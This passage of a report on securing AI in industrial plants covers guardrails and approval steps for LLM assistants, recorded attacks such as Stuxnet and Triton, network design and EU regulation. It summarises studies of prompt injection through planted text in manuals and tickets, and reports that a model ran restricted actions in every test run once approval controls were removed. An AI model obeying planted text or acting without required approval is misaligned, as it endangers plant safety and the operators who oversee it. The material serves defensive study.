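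If an assistant has to act, the plant can give it a short list of permitted actions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security system in which the model chooses from such a list. Other software checks each value and fills in a prepared command. With this design, the waterworks assistant could request an inspection of pump 3 but could not write a new command for the pump's controller.

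In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) added a separate approval step to an assistant that works with a computer model of the Greek transmission grid. When the assistant proposes a restricted action, the software issues a single-use approval code tied to that exact action and its values. The action runs only after the operator approves it, and by default the code expires after five minutes.

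With the controls in place, no restricted action ran without approval in 1,416 test runs with four models. When the researchers removed them, the main model carried out the restricted action in all 45 runs that should have required approval. The controls added only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

The evidence is weaker for real switching decisions because the restricted actions were simulations and forecasts. A program played the operator and approved the proposals, so the study did not test whether people would reject bad ones. Only one of the 14 adversarial tasks involved an instruction hidden in retrieved text. The main model also fetched the wrong data in 11 of 310 routine runs, for example solar output instead of wind, although every number it showed was genuine.

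### Checking proposals with conventional software

Conventional software can calculate what a proposed action would do without reading the text that led to it. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested a program that calculates the power flows each proposed action would produce and blocks any action that would overload a line or cut off part of the grid. In the three-line example, it would calculate 600 MW on line C, above the 400 MW limit, and reject the switching.

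In 500 simulated attacks, Rafy's program blocked all 421 unsafe proposals. A check of each command's format let all 421 through, and a text filter let 210 through. The proposals came from a random generator set to produce unsafe actions, not from a language model. The safety check also used the same grid model that defined which actions were unsafe, so the result mainly shows that the program applied its rules correctly.

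When the lines' real limits were 20% lower than those in the program's records, the program accepted 30% of unsafe actions. In the three-line example, it would also approve the switching if someone had copied the false 650 MW limit into its records. Like Xia's safety gate, the check needs information from a source the attacker cannot change.

Plants also have to decide whether the assistant may skip the check. Xia gave two Claude models an improved gate, which used independent meters, as an optional tool. Haiku 5.5 used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce the models' voltage violations, because nearly all of them came from requests the gate had wrongly approved. But a simple program that never used the gate voluntarily caused 72 violations when it was optional and none when it was compulsory, although the compulsory gate also blocked all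 the program's safe requests.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies a similar idea to maintenance. Its agent reads sensor data from aircraft engines, retrieves repair procedures and issues work orders. If an engine has 40 flights left before it needs maintenance, it should have about 30 left after ten more flights. The software therefore stops predictions that rise or fall too quickly. It also uses the sensor data to calculate how urgent the maintenance is, and rejects a work order that gives a different urgency.

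Planted text changed the urgency in 29% of cases when a defensive prompt was the only protection, and in none with these checks. The second result follows from the design, because the agent's choice has to match the calculated urgency. An attacker can still change another part of the order, such as the component to replace, and Arunkumar and colleagues confirm that their software does not stop this.

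### The case for limited advisory use

CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. The experiments with planted text add another reason, since even a model that rarely invents facts can repeat a false one from a document.

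The agencies do see a use for language models in routine work and maintenance planning. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) argues for using them in control rooms, where operators handle complex problems under time pressure. A model can turn a request in ordinary language into a list of proposed actions, which existing grid software can check before anyone carries them out. Mylonas and colleagues counted five to eight steps to get a result from their control-room dashboard, but only one request to get it from the assistant. They have not yet tested whether operators make better decisions with the assistant.

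Using an assistant for advice is easiest to justify when staff have time to check its answer against a source the assistant did not supply. The technician at the waterworks can ask the assistant where the bearing limit appears and then open the approved manual. The grid operator in the CSIRO scenario also received only advice, but had much less time to check it. Organizations therefore need to decide before an emergency which questions staff may ask the assistant, and which ratings and procedures they must look up elsewhere.

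## What recorded attacks on industrial plants show

As of early December 2026, no publicly documented attack has tampered with an AI's training data, model or server inside an industrial plant. Intruders have broken into AI companies, including Hugging Face, and into AI servers in other industries. The documented attacks on plants hit controllers, safety systems, network devices and ordinary computers. An AI in the same plant would get its data from or through these machines, so the attacks show how close intruders can come to it.

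Investigators have described three campaigns in unusual detail.

| Target | Entry route | What the attackers altered | What operators saw | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, from about 2007 (Stuxnet) | Infected engineering files | PLCs that protected the centrifuges | Recorded normal readings | Uncertain |
| Petrochemical plant, Saudi Arabia, 2017 (Triton) | Corporate network, then OT network | Safety controllers | Unexplained shutdowns | Two emergency shutdowns |
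| Wind and solar farms, Poland, 2025 | Remote-access devices on the internet | Substation control equipment | Loss of contact with the sites | None; generation continued |
| Smaller heat and power plant, Poland, 2025 | A private mobile network | PLCs and network devices | A shutdown that looked like a contractor's mistake | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly |

### Stuxnet's recorded readings

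Stuxnet was malware built to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, analyses the oldest known version, which someone submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. This version hid in the project files that engineers use to program Siemens PLCs. It spread when people shared those files by USB drive or email, so it could reach a network with no internet connection.

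Natanz ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. They broke often, and Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes the protection system that kept the process going. When a centrifuge vibrated, valves cut it off from the rest. If the gas pressure then rose too far, another valve released the excess. One PLC could control six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. Stuxnet took over these PLCs and attacked in four steps:

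1. It waited for the process to become steady, which could take about 30 days.
2. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings.
3. It replayed the recording in a loop while it closed the valves on most centrifuges, which would raise the pressure.
4. When the pressure had changed enough, or after about two hours, it moved another set of valves, waited a few minutes and reset itself.

The PLC's genuine program kept running throughout, but on the replayed readings. The protection logic, alarms and control-room screens therefore all received the same false data, and an anomaly detector connected to the PLC would have too. A detector with readings from elsewhere in the plant would have been more likely to catch the attack, as in the tests by Erba and colleagues. A program that checked for exact repeats might also have detected the loop, since real sensor noise does not repeat every 21 seconds.

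Nobody knows how much damage Stuxnet's valve attack caused. Later versions changed the centrifuges' speed instead, and McDonald and colleagues take this as a sign that the valve attack had not fully achieved its purpose. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien conclude in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that Stuxnet was meant to reprogram PLCs and hide the changes from operators. But Langner points out that there is no information on how many PLCs it infected, and that the problems inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause.

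### Triton and the safety system

Triton is malware that targets a plant's safety instrumented system, the separate equipment that shuts the plant down in an emergency. It is unrelated to NVIDIA's inference server of the same name. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), attackers used the Triton malware against a petrochemical plant in June and August 2017. The US government has attributed the malware to a Russian state research institute.

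The attackers moved from the corporate network to the operational technology network and then to the safety system. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that the attackers had been in the corporate network for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers. The plant had not properly separated its safety network, and poor security practices left the controllers open to reprogramming. The attackers reprogrammed the controllers from an engineering workstation, according to FireEye's original report, quoted by CircleID (2017).

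The Triton malware posed as the program that engineers use to read safety logs, and altered the controllers' firmware in memory. In *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the attackers wanted the safety system to fail while it appeared to work normally. But the malware had bugs, and on two occasions several controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down.

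The plant lost production but suffered no reported physical damage. The staff who supported the safety system did not recognise the attack at first, and the company called in cybersecurity specialists only after repeated failures. After the August shutdown, the attackers got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

The Triton attack shows that the same intruder can reach both a plant's AI and the safety system that an operator might expect to catch a misled AI's mistakes. The safety controllers did stop the plant, but if the malware had worked, they might not have done so in an emergency.

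### The December 2025 attacks in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, they got in through a device at each site that served as both a firewall and a gateway for remote staff. Anyone on the internet could reach its login page, and a password was enough to enter. Much of the equipment behind it still had default passwords.

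At most of the farms, the attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto remote terminal units, which pass measurements and commands between a site and the grid operator. The units then restarted endlessly. Some units could have checked the firmware's digital signature, but nobody had turned the check on, and a known flaw would have let an attacker bypass it. Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska reports that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid.

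An AI forecast that used live output from these farms would have stopped receiving it. The attackers might also have been able to make the units that report measurements send false ones, which would have been less obvious. Someone who can replace a unit's firmware can probably do this, though falsifying measurements takes more skill than making the unit crash.

The attackers also entered a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Suspicious activity there had begun by May 2025, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was behind all of it. The intruders stole the database of user accounts and looked through computers with "scada" in their names. On 29 December they launched a wiper, malware that destroys files, on more than 100 computers. Security software stopped it when it began to alter decoy files. The accounts they used let them move freely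 through the organisation's systems, so they could probably have changed an AI's training archive if one was stored there.

The attack on a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, became public only in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reconstructs the route:

1. The attackers entered a wind farm through its firewall.
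2. They logged in to a router that connected the wind farm to the grid operator over a private mobile network.
3. They searched that network and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password.
4. Through this controller they entered the plant's OT network, which they explored between 18 and 25 December.
5. On 29 December they stopped Siemens PLCs and set new passwords to lock staff out.

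The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, but customers still had heat. Maintenance was under way, so staff assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. They began repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, and reset the PLCs before reloading the PLC programs from backups. This shortened the outage but erased the PLCs' logs.

The only direct link between the wind farm and the heat plant was a shared mobile network, which let any device connect to any other. CERT Polska found that this arrangement is common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. A small AI computer connected to such a network would be just as easy for an intruder to find.

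Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), while the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports a formal attribution to the FSB in July 2026. CERT Polska has not attributed the attack on the smaller plant.

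### How often intruders get this far

Public figures on industrial intrusions count very different things, such as infected devices and people sent deceptive emails. The US Department of Justice alleges that FSB officers and their accomplices put malware on more than 17,000 devices between 2012 and 2014, including controllers at energy companies, partly by hiding a program called Havex in genuine software updates from makers of control systems. In a later phase, they sent deceptive emails to more than 3,300 people at over 500 companies and organisations. Some of these attacks worked, but the best-known one reached only computers on the business network of a nuclear plant's operator, which had no direct connection to the controls.

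Poland's Internal Security Agency reported breaches at water treatment plants in five towns in 2025, according to UNITED24 Media. In 2026, attackers linked to Iran disrupted American water and energy companies through PLCs connected to the internet. Tom's Hardware's *US cybersecurity agency issues an urgent alert* mentions downtime and financial losses. Attackers can reach internet-connected PLCs directly, without first spending a long time inside a corporate network.

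None of these figures measures the share of plants that intruders reach each year. An intruder may be unable to operate a pump from an infected device, and a breached waterworks may have lost only office files.

Much of the other evidence comes from security companies that sell protection against such attacks. FireEye, which named Triton, reported finding the same attackers at another critical infrastructure site and recommended its own monitoring product on the same page. Dragos also sells software that monitors industrial networks. This commercial interest doesn't mean the incidents are false, but these companies mostly see their own customers and organisations that have asked for help, so their counts are a poor guide to plants in general.

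### Attackers who use AI

Attackers have used AI as a tool in recent attacks. This differs from attacking a plant's AI, since a script written by a language model works just as well against a plant that has no AI. In Poland, the attackers also struck a manufacturer with a wiper, and CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote part of it. The code contained nonsensical comments. It overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but this was slower than overwriting the whole file.

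In August 2026, five US agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 PLCs, the same family of controllers that the attackers had stopped at the Polish heat plant. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes attackers who search the internet for S7 PLCs with outdated software or weak logins, then use AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools to read and change the PLCs' memory and programs. Their targets include PLC models with built-in safety functions.

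The agencies believe the attackers are studying their targets and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption. The agencies name no victim and describe no physical damage. A summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University also distinguishes this activity from confirmed destructive attacks.

An attacker with the access the agencies describe could also read a PLC's memory to collect the normal readings needed to deceive an anomaly detector with the learning-based method of Erba and colleagues. The agencies do not report that anyone has collected data for this purpose.

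On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. It did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, including some attacks at critical infrastructure organisations.

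The FBI's main example of largely automated cyberattacks is ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for security testing. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the bureau published 102 internet addresses linked to the activity and advised organisations to contain such attacks automatically. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of press coverage, people still choose the targets and supervise the tools. The tools automate the steps from finding a way in to stealing data. The FBI's warning is evidence that intrusion is becoming faster and cheaper, but not that these tools have manipulated industrial equipment.

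### Why the lack of a public case is weak evidence

Each of the three campaigns came to light, at least in part, through luck or the attackers' mistakes. No antivirus company understood the 2007 Stuxnet sample when it arrived. The Langner Group (2013) argues that nobody would have discovered this version without the cruder one that followed. Bugs in Triton exposed it. At the smaller Polish plant, staff had filed a report for information only, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. It could reconstruct the attackers' route only because one router ran old software that kept its logs after a reset.

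An attack that worked as intended might leave no such trace. A poisoned anomaly detector fails to raise an alarm but shuts nothing down. Staff who noticed its errors would probably blame drift and retrain it, much as the Polish staff blamed a contractor. Even a recognised attack may stay private. The owner of the Saudi plant has never publicly identified itself. CERT Polska wants companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which is more than EU law requires.

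Suppose the public learns of one in five attacks on plants' AI, and that each case is independent. If there had been five attacks, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. With twenty attacks, it would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The true share is unknown, but on these assumptions the lack of a public case is evidence against many hidden attacks but only weak evidence against a few.

There may also have been few AI systems to attack. Stuxnet and Triton came before most plants used any machine learning, and the Polish reports do not mention whether the sites used it. Attackers may also not have needed to target AI. In Poland, they could use default passwords to disable equipment directly, which is much easier than misleading a model.

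### Which laboratory assumptions the cases support

Most of the experiments on industrial AI start with an attacker who already has some access. The recorded attacks make it credible that a real attacker could get much of that access, but they don't provide the same support for what the researchers then did with it.

| What attackers have done in plants | What remains untested outside the laboratory |
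|---|---|
| Replayed old readings inside a PLC (Stuxnet) | Calculating new readings to deceive a learned detector |
| Stayed in a network for a year or more (Triton) | Controlling a sensor through several retrainings |
| Hidden malware in suppliers' updates (Havex) | Delivering a poisoned model to a plant |
| Altered a controller's firmware in memory (Triton) | Flipping bits in a model's weights |
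| Gained powerful accounts across a company's network (Poland) | Changing a historian or an inference server |
| Reached 30 or more sites in one campaign (Poland) | Sending false measurements that agree with one another |

Planted text in manuals or maintenance tickets has no counterpart in these cases, so the evidence for that threat comes entirely from experiments.

How much attackers know about a plant varies greatly. Before attacking, Stuxnet checked the labels of valves and sensors against the layout of Natanz, down to the number of centrifuges in each of a cascade's 15 stages. Some attackers can therefore learn a process in the detail that the most demanding concealment attacks require. The Polish attackers knew less. They failed to connect to some of the heat plant's motor drives because they tried the wrong port. Kravchik and colleagues assume an attacker who knows a detector's weights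 and retraining schedule. No public case shows such an attacker, although an intruder who controlled the server could probably copy both.

Gradual poisoning also takes time. If a plant retrained its detector monthly and the attacker needed five retrainings, the attacker would have to control the sensor for about five months. The Triton attackers were in the corporate network for more than five months, but there is no evidence that they controlled a sensor during that time.

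When an attacker feeds false data into a power grid, the position of the compromised sites matters more than their number. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the attacker usually needed only 10 meters, but they had to be the ones that depended on the quantity the attacker wanted to falsify. The Polish attackers reached 30 sites, but they seem to have taken whatever sites they could enter, and a random 30 would rarely include the right 10.

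## Limiting access to AI systems and their data

The attackers in Poland got in through remote-access devices that anyone on the internet could reach. Operators can reduce the number of routes into an AI system and from it into the rest of the plant. The most complete official plan for this is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the joint guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and other partners.

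### Deciding whether the plant needs AI

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to check whether an established tool would do the job before adopting AI. AI adds hardware, software and connections that all need protection. A fixed alarm on a water tank's level, for example, needs no training data and has no model file to tamper with.

The agencies describe a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, it sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It also limits how much network capacity data collection may use and requires false alarms to be rare. But the only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure would usually be worse, and an attacker who poisoned the model would probably want to cause one. An operator that copies this example should also limit the share of failures the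 model misses.

An operator that chooses AI should then make an inventory of its AI components and everything that relies on them. For example, if a maintenance forecast feeds a program that orders spare parts, tampering with the forecast would also affect the orders, so the inventory should include both the forecasting system and the ordering program. It should also include vendor devices with built-in AI, some of which need an internet connection to work.

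### Controlling who can read plant data

An attacker can use plant data without changing it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that collecting measurements in one place helps attackers plan a more precise attack. The learning-based attack by Erba and colleagues worked with only 16 hours of recorded traffic, and a store of training data may hold years of it.

The agencies give particular priority to two kinds of data. Network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic stay useful to an attacker for a long time because plants change slowly. Individual pressure or temperature readings soon lose their value, but a model trained on them may keep some of the information for longer.

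Operators should know where their training data is, who can view or change it, and how vendors use it. A vendor based abroad may have to obey a foreign government's orders about the data. The simplest precaution is to send vendors only the data they need. For example, a vendor that forecasts a tank's level needs the level, the flows and the valve positions, but not a diagram of the network.

### Vendor contracts and testing

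Since operators often cannot inspect a vendor's device, they depend on what the vendor agrees to tell them. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend contracts that require the vendor to:

- explain which AI features a product contains and where the models run, and supply a software bill of materials
- report any sign that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action
- follow the operator's rules on where plant data may go and whether the vendor may train on it
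- let the operator turn AI features on and off.

The agencies also suggest asking whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

The duty to report bad advice covers more than ordinary vulnerability reporting. Suppose the maker of a bottle-inspection camera finds that the camera labels cracked bottles "sound" when they are wet. The software has no security flaw, so the maker might not issue a security notice, but with this clause in the contract, it would have to tell the plant.

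A small waterworks may have little power to negotiate such terms with a large supplier. Contracts also cannot prevent a break-in. They are most useful for settling who installs updates and who responds to an incident. Customers who exposed monitoring software on servers rented from Voltage Park may not have realised that these tasks were their job.

The agencies recommend testing an AI system on separate equipment before it goes into service. Engineers can start with a simple simulation, which allows quick changes, then move on to a realistic copy that includes physical controllers. They should try the system in the plant only after these tests. An operator that cannot afford a test system can ask what the vendor tested and on which software versions. The agencies also warn against exposing real production data on test systems, which often have weaker protection than the plant.

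### A one-way design

CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out and the AI has no standing access back in. They recommend one-way transfer and a staging area with an audit log for data that goes to business networks. The following design, for a waterworks that uses AI to recommend a coagulant dose, combines these measures with their advice on human approval.

1. A program inside the OT network copies a fixed list of signals from the historian once a minute. Nobody outside can ask it for anything else.
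2. The copy passes through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction.
3. A staging server outside the OT network receives the copy, checks it for gaps and impossible values, and records the transfer.
4. The AI host reads the data from the staging server and calculates a dose. It has no account on the OT network and no connection to it.
5. The recommended dose returns by a separate path, which accepts only the name of an approved setting and a number. Software on the OT side checks the number against fixed limits, and an operator approves it before it reaches the PLC.

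A drawback of the diode is that the staging server cannot confirm receipt or request a missing minute of data. The export program therefore has to number its transfers so that the server can detect gaps, and it may need to send everything twice.

The safest return path is for an operator to read the dose on one screen and type it into another. This takes time and allows typing errors, but it leaves no network connection for an intruder to use. An automated path gives an intruder a possible way into the plant, even if it accepts only one setting, and engineers will probably want to add more settings over time.

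| Attack | Effect with this design |
|---|---|
| An intruder takes over the AI host and tries to reach a PLC | Blocked, because the host has no connection to the OT network |
| Planted text makes an AI assistant issue a pump command | Blocked, unless the return path accepts that command |
| An intruder on the AI host changes the recommended dose | Passes if the dose is within the limits and the operator approves it |
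| An intruder overloads the AI host | The recommendations stop, but the PLC continues with the last approved dose |
| Someone falsifies a sensor reading | The false reading flows out to the AI |
| Someone gradually poisons the data through a sensor | The poison reaches the training store |
| A trusted supplier sends an update with a hidden fault | Passes, because the operator's own procedure lets it in |

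The design restricts where data can go but cannot ensure that the data is true. Suppose a false reading makes dirty water look clear, and the AI recommends cutting the dose from 30 to 20 mg per litre. An operator who checks the advice against the same reading will probably approve it. Without a limit on the size of changes, that single approval would allow the full cut. If the return path allows a change of only 2 mg per litre each hour, the full cut takes five approvals over four hours, which gives staff time to run a laboratory test.

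This design makes model updates safer because the new file goes to the AI host and never enters the OT network. A malicious file could take over the host but could not reach a PLC directly. However, a faulty model could still recommend a bad dose within the limits.

The diode also protects only its own connection. If a contractor can log in to the PLCs through a separate remote-access device, as at the Polish wind farms, an intruder can use that device and bypass the AI.

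### Cloud services and AI that acts in real time

A one-way design suits forecasts and maintenance advice because people can use them without the AI system automatically sending anything back. NESO's solar forecast, for example, needs no path to the grid's equipment.

The design is much harder to use with AI that controls equipment. K-water's models make a prediction every one to five minutes. If an operator had to approve each one, a single model would require 288 to 1,440 approvals a day, too many for anyone to check carefully.

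| Arrangement | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI outside the OT network, with human approval | An intruder on the AI host cannot act alone | Too slow for frequent adjustments |
| AI outside the OT network, with an automatic return path | Faster, and software can limit each change | An intruder can send any value within the limits |
| AI inside the OT network, beside the controller | Fast, and works without the internet | An intruder who takes over the AI is already inside |

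The best choice depends on how quickly the process can become dangerous. A waterworks that adjusts its chemical dose every few minutes could probably use an automatic return path with tight limits. If a process needs an answer within a second, the AI would need to be nearby, and engineers would have to put it in its own network segment and control how updates reach it.

CISA and ASD's ACSC acknowledge this tension but do not resolve it. They note that AI may be too slow for some operational technology tasks, that using the cloud can add delay, and that timing matters more when AI takes part in control. They advise operators to keep control of critical functions wherever the AI runs and to be able to return to conventional control. For cloud services, they want contracts to state who is responsible for access, data protection, incidents and audits.

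### Zero trust and old equipment

The US agency CISA wrote *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (29 April 2026) with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State. Under zero trust, the operator doesn't trust a computer or user just because it is on the internal network. The operator checks identity and permissions for each access request, and plans as if an intruder were already inside. The guide isn't about AI, but its principles also apply to computers that run AI, since they need access to plant data.

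CISA and its partners reject simply copying office security into a plant, because some equipment is decades old and has to run continuously, and a failed login during an emergency could endanger people. They therefore allow operators to put protection around a device that cannot be secured directly. The last column of the next table lists a weakness that remains after each measure.

| Problem | What the guide allows | What remains exposed |
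|---|---|---|
| The controller cannot check users properly | A second login factor at a jump host, a secured computer that all remote users must pass through | The controller, to anyone already past the jump host |
| Operators share one account | Physical controls, and a procedure for when staff leave | Logs may not show who did what |
| Messages have no authentication | Gateways that carry them through a secure tunnel | The stretch between the gateway and the device |
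| Scanning may knock a device offline | Passive monitoring of network traffic | Devices that the monitoring does not cover |
| Staff cannot install an update yet | Isolation, fewer connections and closer monitoring | The flaw itself |

The guide also allows "break-glass" accounts, which staff can use in an emergency when normal access fails. These need short lifespans and strict auditing, because an attacker who stole one would have the same freedom as the staff.

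The agencies generally consider signing messages inside a plant more important than encrypting them. If a signature's certificate expires, the reading is still legible and the plant can keep running, whereas an encryption failure could stop communication. Signing would block many attacks that alter measurements on their way to an AI, but not those that make the sensor itself give a false reading.

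The guide's most useful idea for AI is setting permissions for each data point. An operator could let a model read the tank level and the inlet flow, but write to neither. An old PLC may be unable to enforce this, so a gateway in front of it would have to. CISA and ASD's ACSC also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, separate from people and other machines. Otherwise, investigators could not tell whether a person or the AI had adjusted a valve.

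Many security products now rely on a connection to the vendor's cloud. For these, CISA and its partners recommend placing a staging server between the office and OT networks to download updates and pass them to the OT network. An operator could use the same method to update an AI model on a device beside the production line. The agencies warn that staff can misconfigure the divisions between networks and that someone can bridge even an isolated network, such as with a USB drive.

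### What is binding in late 2026

The joint guidance is voluntary, and the zero trust guide consists of recommendations. Some laws that affect industrial AI are in force, but the EU's requirements for securing high-risk AI do not yet apply.

| Law or standard | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for AI in critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI |
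| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 | Security of hardware and software products |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Binding through national laws | Cybersecurity of operators in energy, water and other sectors |
| NERC Critical Infrastructure Protection standards | Binding on the owners and operators they cover | Cybersecurity of the North American bulk power system |
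| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Security of industrial control systems |
| ETSI baseline for AI | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Security of AI models and systems |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Managing the risks of AI |

NIS2 requires operators to manage their cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and to report significant incidents. It covers an AI server as part of the operator's systems but sets no detailed rules for AI. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers, who must report actively exploited flaws in their products.

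The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the American electricity standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces them in the United States. They cover a computer according to its effect on the grid, whether or not it runs AI. The central test is whether the computer's failure or misuse could harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. An AI that adjusts a large power plant could meet this test, while one that plans next month's maintenance probably would not. The standards generally exclude local distribution grids, so they would offer little protection against an attack like the one Xia simulated on small solar installations.

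### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 is the most direct legal requirement to secure AI in critical infrastructure. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and pretrained models, and against inputs designed to deceive a model.

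*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that unwanted changes in a model's output can come from the model, its input or its training data, with or without an attacker. Article 15 of the Act covers both accidents and attacks, but its list of AI-specific attacks does not name the inference server or the computer's memory. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu partly fills this gap by stating that developers should consider the underlying computing infrastructure.

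Developers must also state their system's accuracy and how they measured it. The article does not prescribe one measure for every system, so the developer of an anomaly detector might state an F1 score and leave out the false-negative rate.

The EU rules for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products. The lawmakers blame late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

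Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model line, so a vendor that sells one unit of an AI controller before that date can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. Since industrial equipment can last for decades, privately owned plants may use exempt AI long after the rules take effect.

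The same regulation lets some products meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, so manufacturers do not have to prove the same thing twice. It also exempts AI in machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk rules. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the separate law on machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements will probably cover AI that performs a safety function in a factory machine.

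### Which systems count as high-risk

Many of the AI systems in a plant will fall outside Article 15. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions for critical infrastructure. The AI must be a safety component, it must help run one of the listed services, and the government must have designated the operator a critical entity. The listed services are digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not listed, although AI in some of their equipment may come under the product rules.

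The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from the draft.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| AI that acts as a pressure sensor in a water network | AI that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline |
| AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water | AI that forecasts electricity demand |
| AI that finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | AI that finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check |
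| Cameras and radar that protect the site of electricity infrastructure | AI that looks for cyberattacks on a grid's networks |

Anomaly detectors appear in both columns, and the two examples differ only slightly. A developer would have to decide whether the tool supports a critical function or only gives an operator more information, and operators may use the same tool for both purposes.

The draft also excludes AI that forecasts grid imbalances because the Commission sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. It excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity too. An attacker who stops such a system from detecting intrusions could make a later attack on the plant much easier, yet Article 15 would not require the system's developer to protect it.

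According to Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, the guidelines are non-binding and the final version should appear by the end of 2026. Some examples may change in that version because the Commission published the draft in May, before the July regulation changed the legal definition of a safety component. The new definition excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control that is unrelated to safety, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety.

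### Standards for industrial AI

IEC 62443 is the main family of standards for industrial cybersecurity. Under it, engineers divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control the connections between them, called conduits. In the coagulant example, the OT network, the staging server and the AI host could be three zones, and the data diode one of the conduits. According to *Zero Trust in OT*, a blog post by the industrial security vendor Nozomi Networks, the International Society of Automation showed in 2024 how operators can use these standards to reach zero trust goals. IEC 62443 provides a good structure for limiting an AI's access, but it does not cover how to test a model for poisoning.

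ETSI, a European standards organisation, has set baseline security requirements for AI from design to disposal. The joint guidance lists an early version, TS 104 223, and ETSI has since issued the baseline as a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard covers AI in general, so a plant would still need industrial standards for matters such as how long a controller may wait for a response.

NIST, the US standards agency, is developing more specific advice. In August 2025, it proposed sets of security controls for different uses of AI, including predictive models. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft on how to apply its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

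CISA and ASD's ACSC acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office computing. They also warn that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that plants require, and that auditors may be unable to trace how a model reached a decision. Tools that explain a model's decisions might help, but the agencies consider it an open question whether they are good enough for industrial use. Until better standards exist, each operator has to combine industrial security rules with general advice on AI and decide how much evidence it needs before connecting a model to equipment.

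## Detecting a failure in the running system

Access controls cannot stop every false reading or faulty update, so operators also need to monitor the AI while it runs.

### What operators can watch

Each signal in the table below reveals some failures and misses others.

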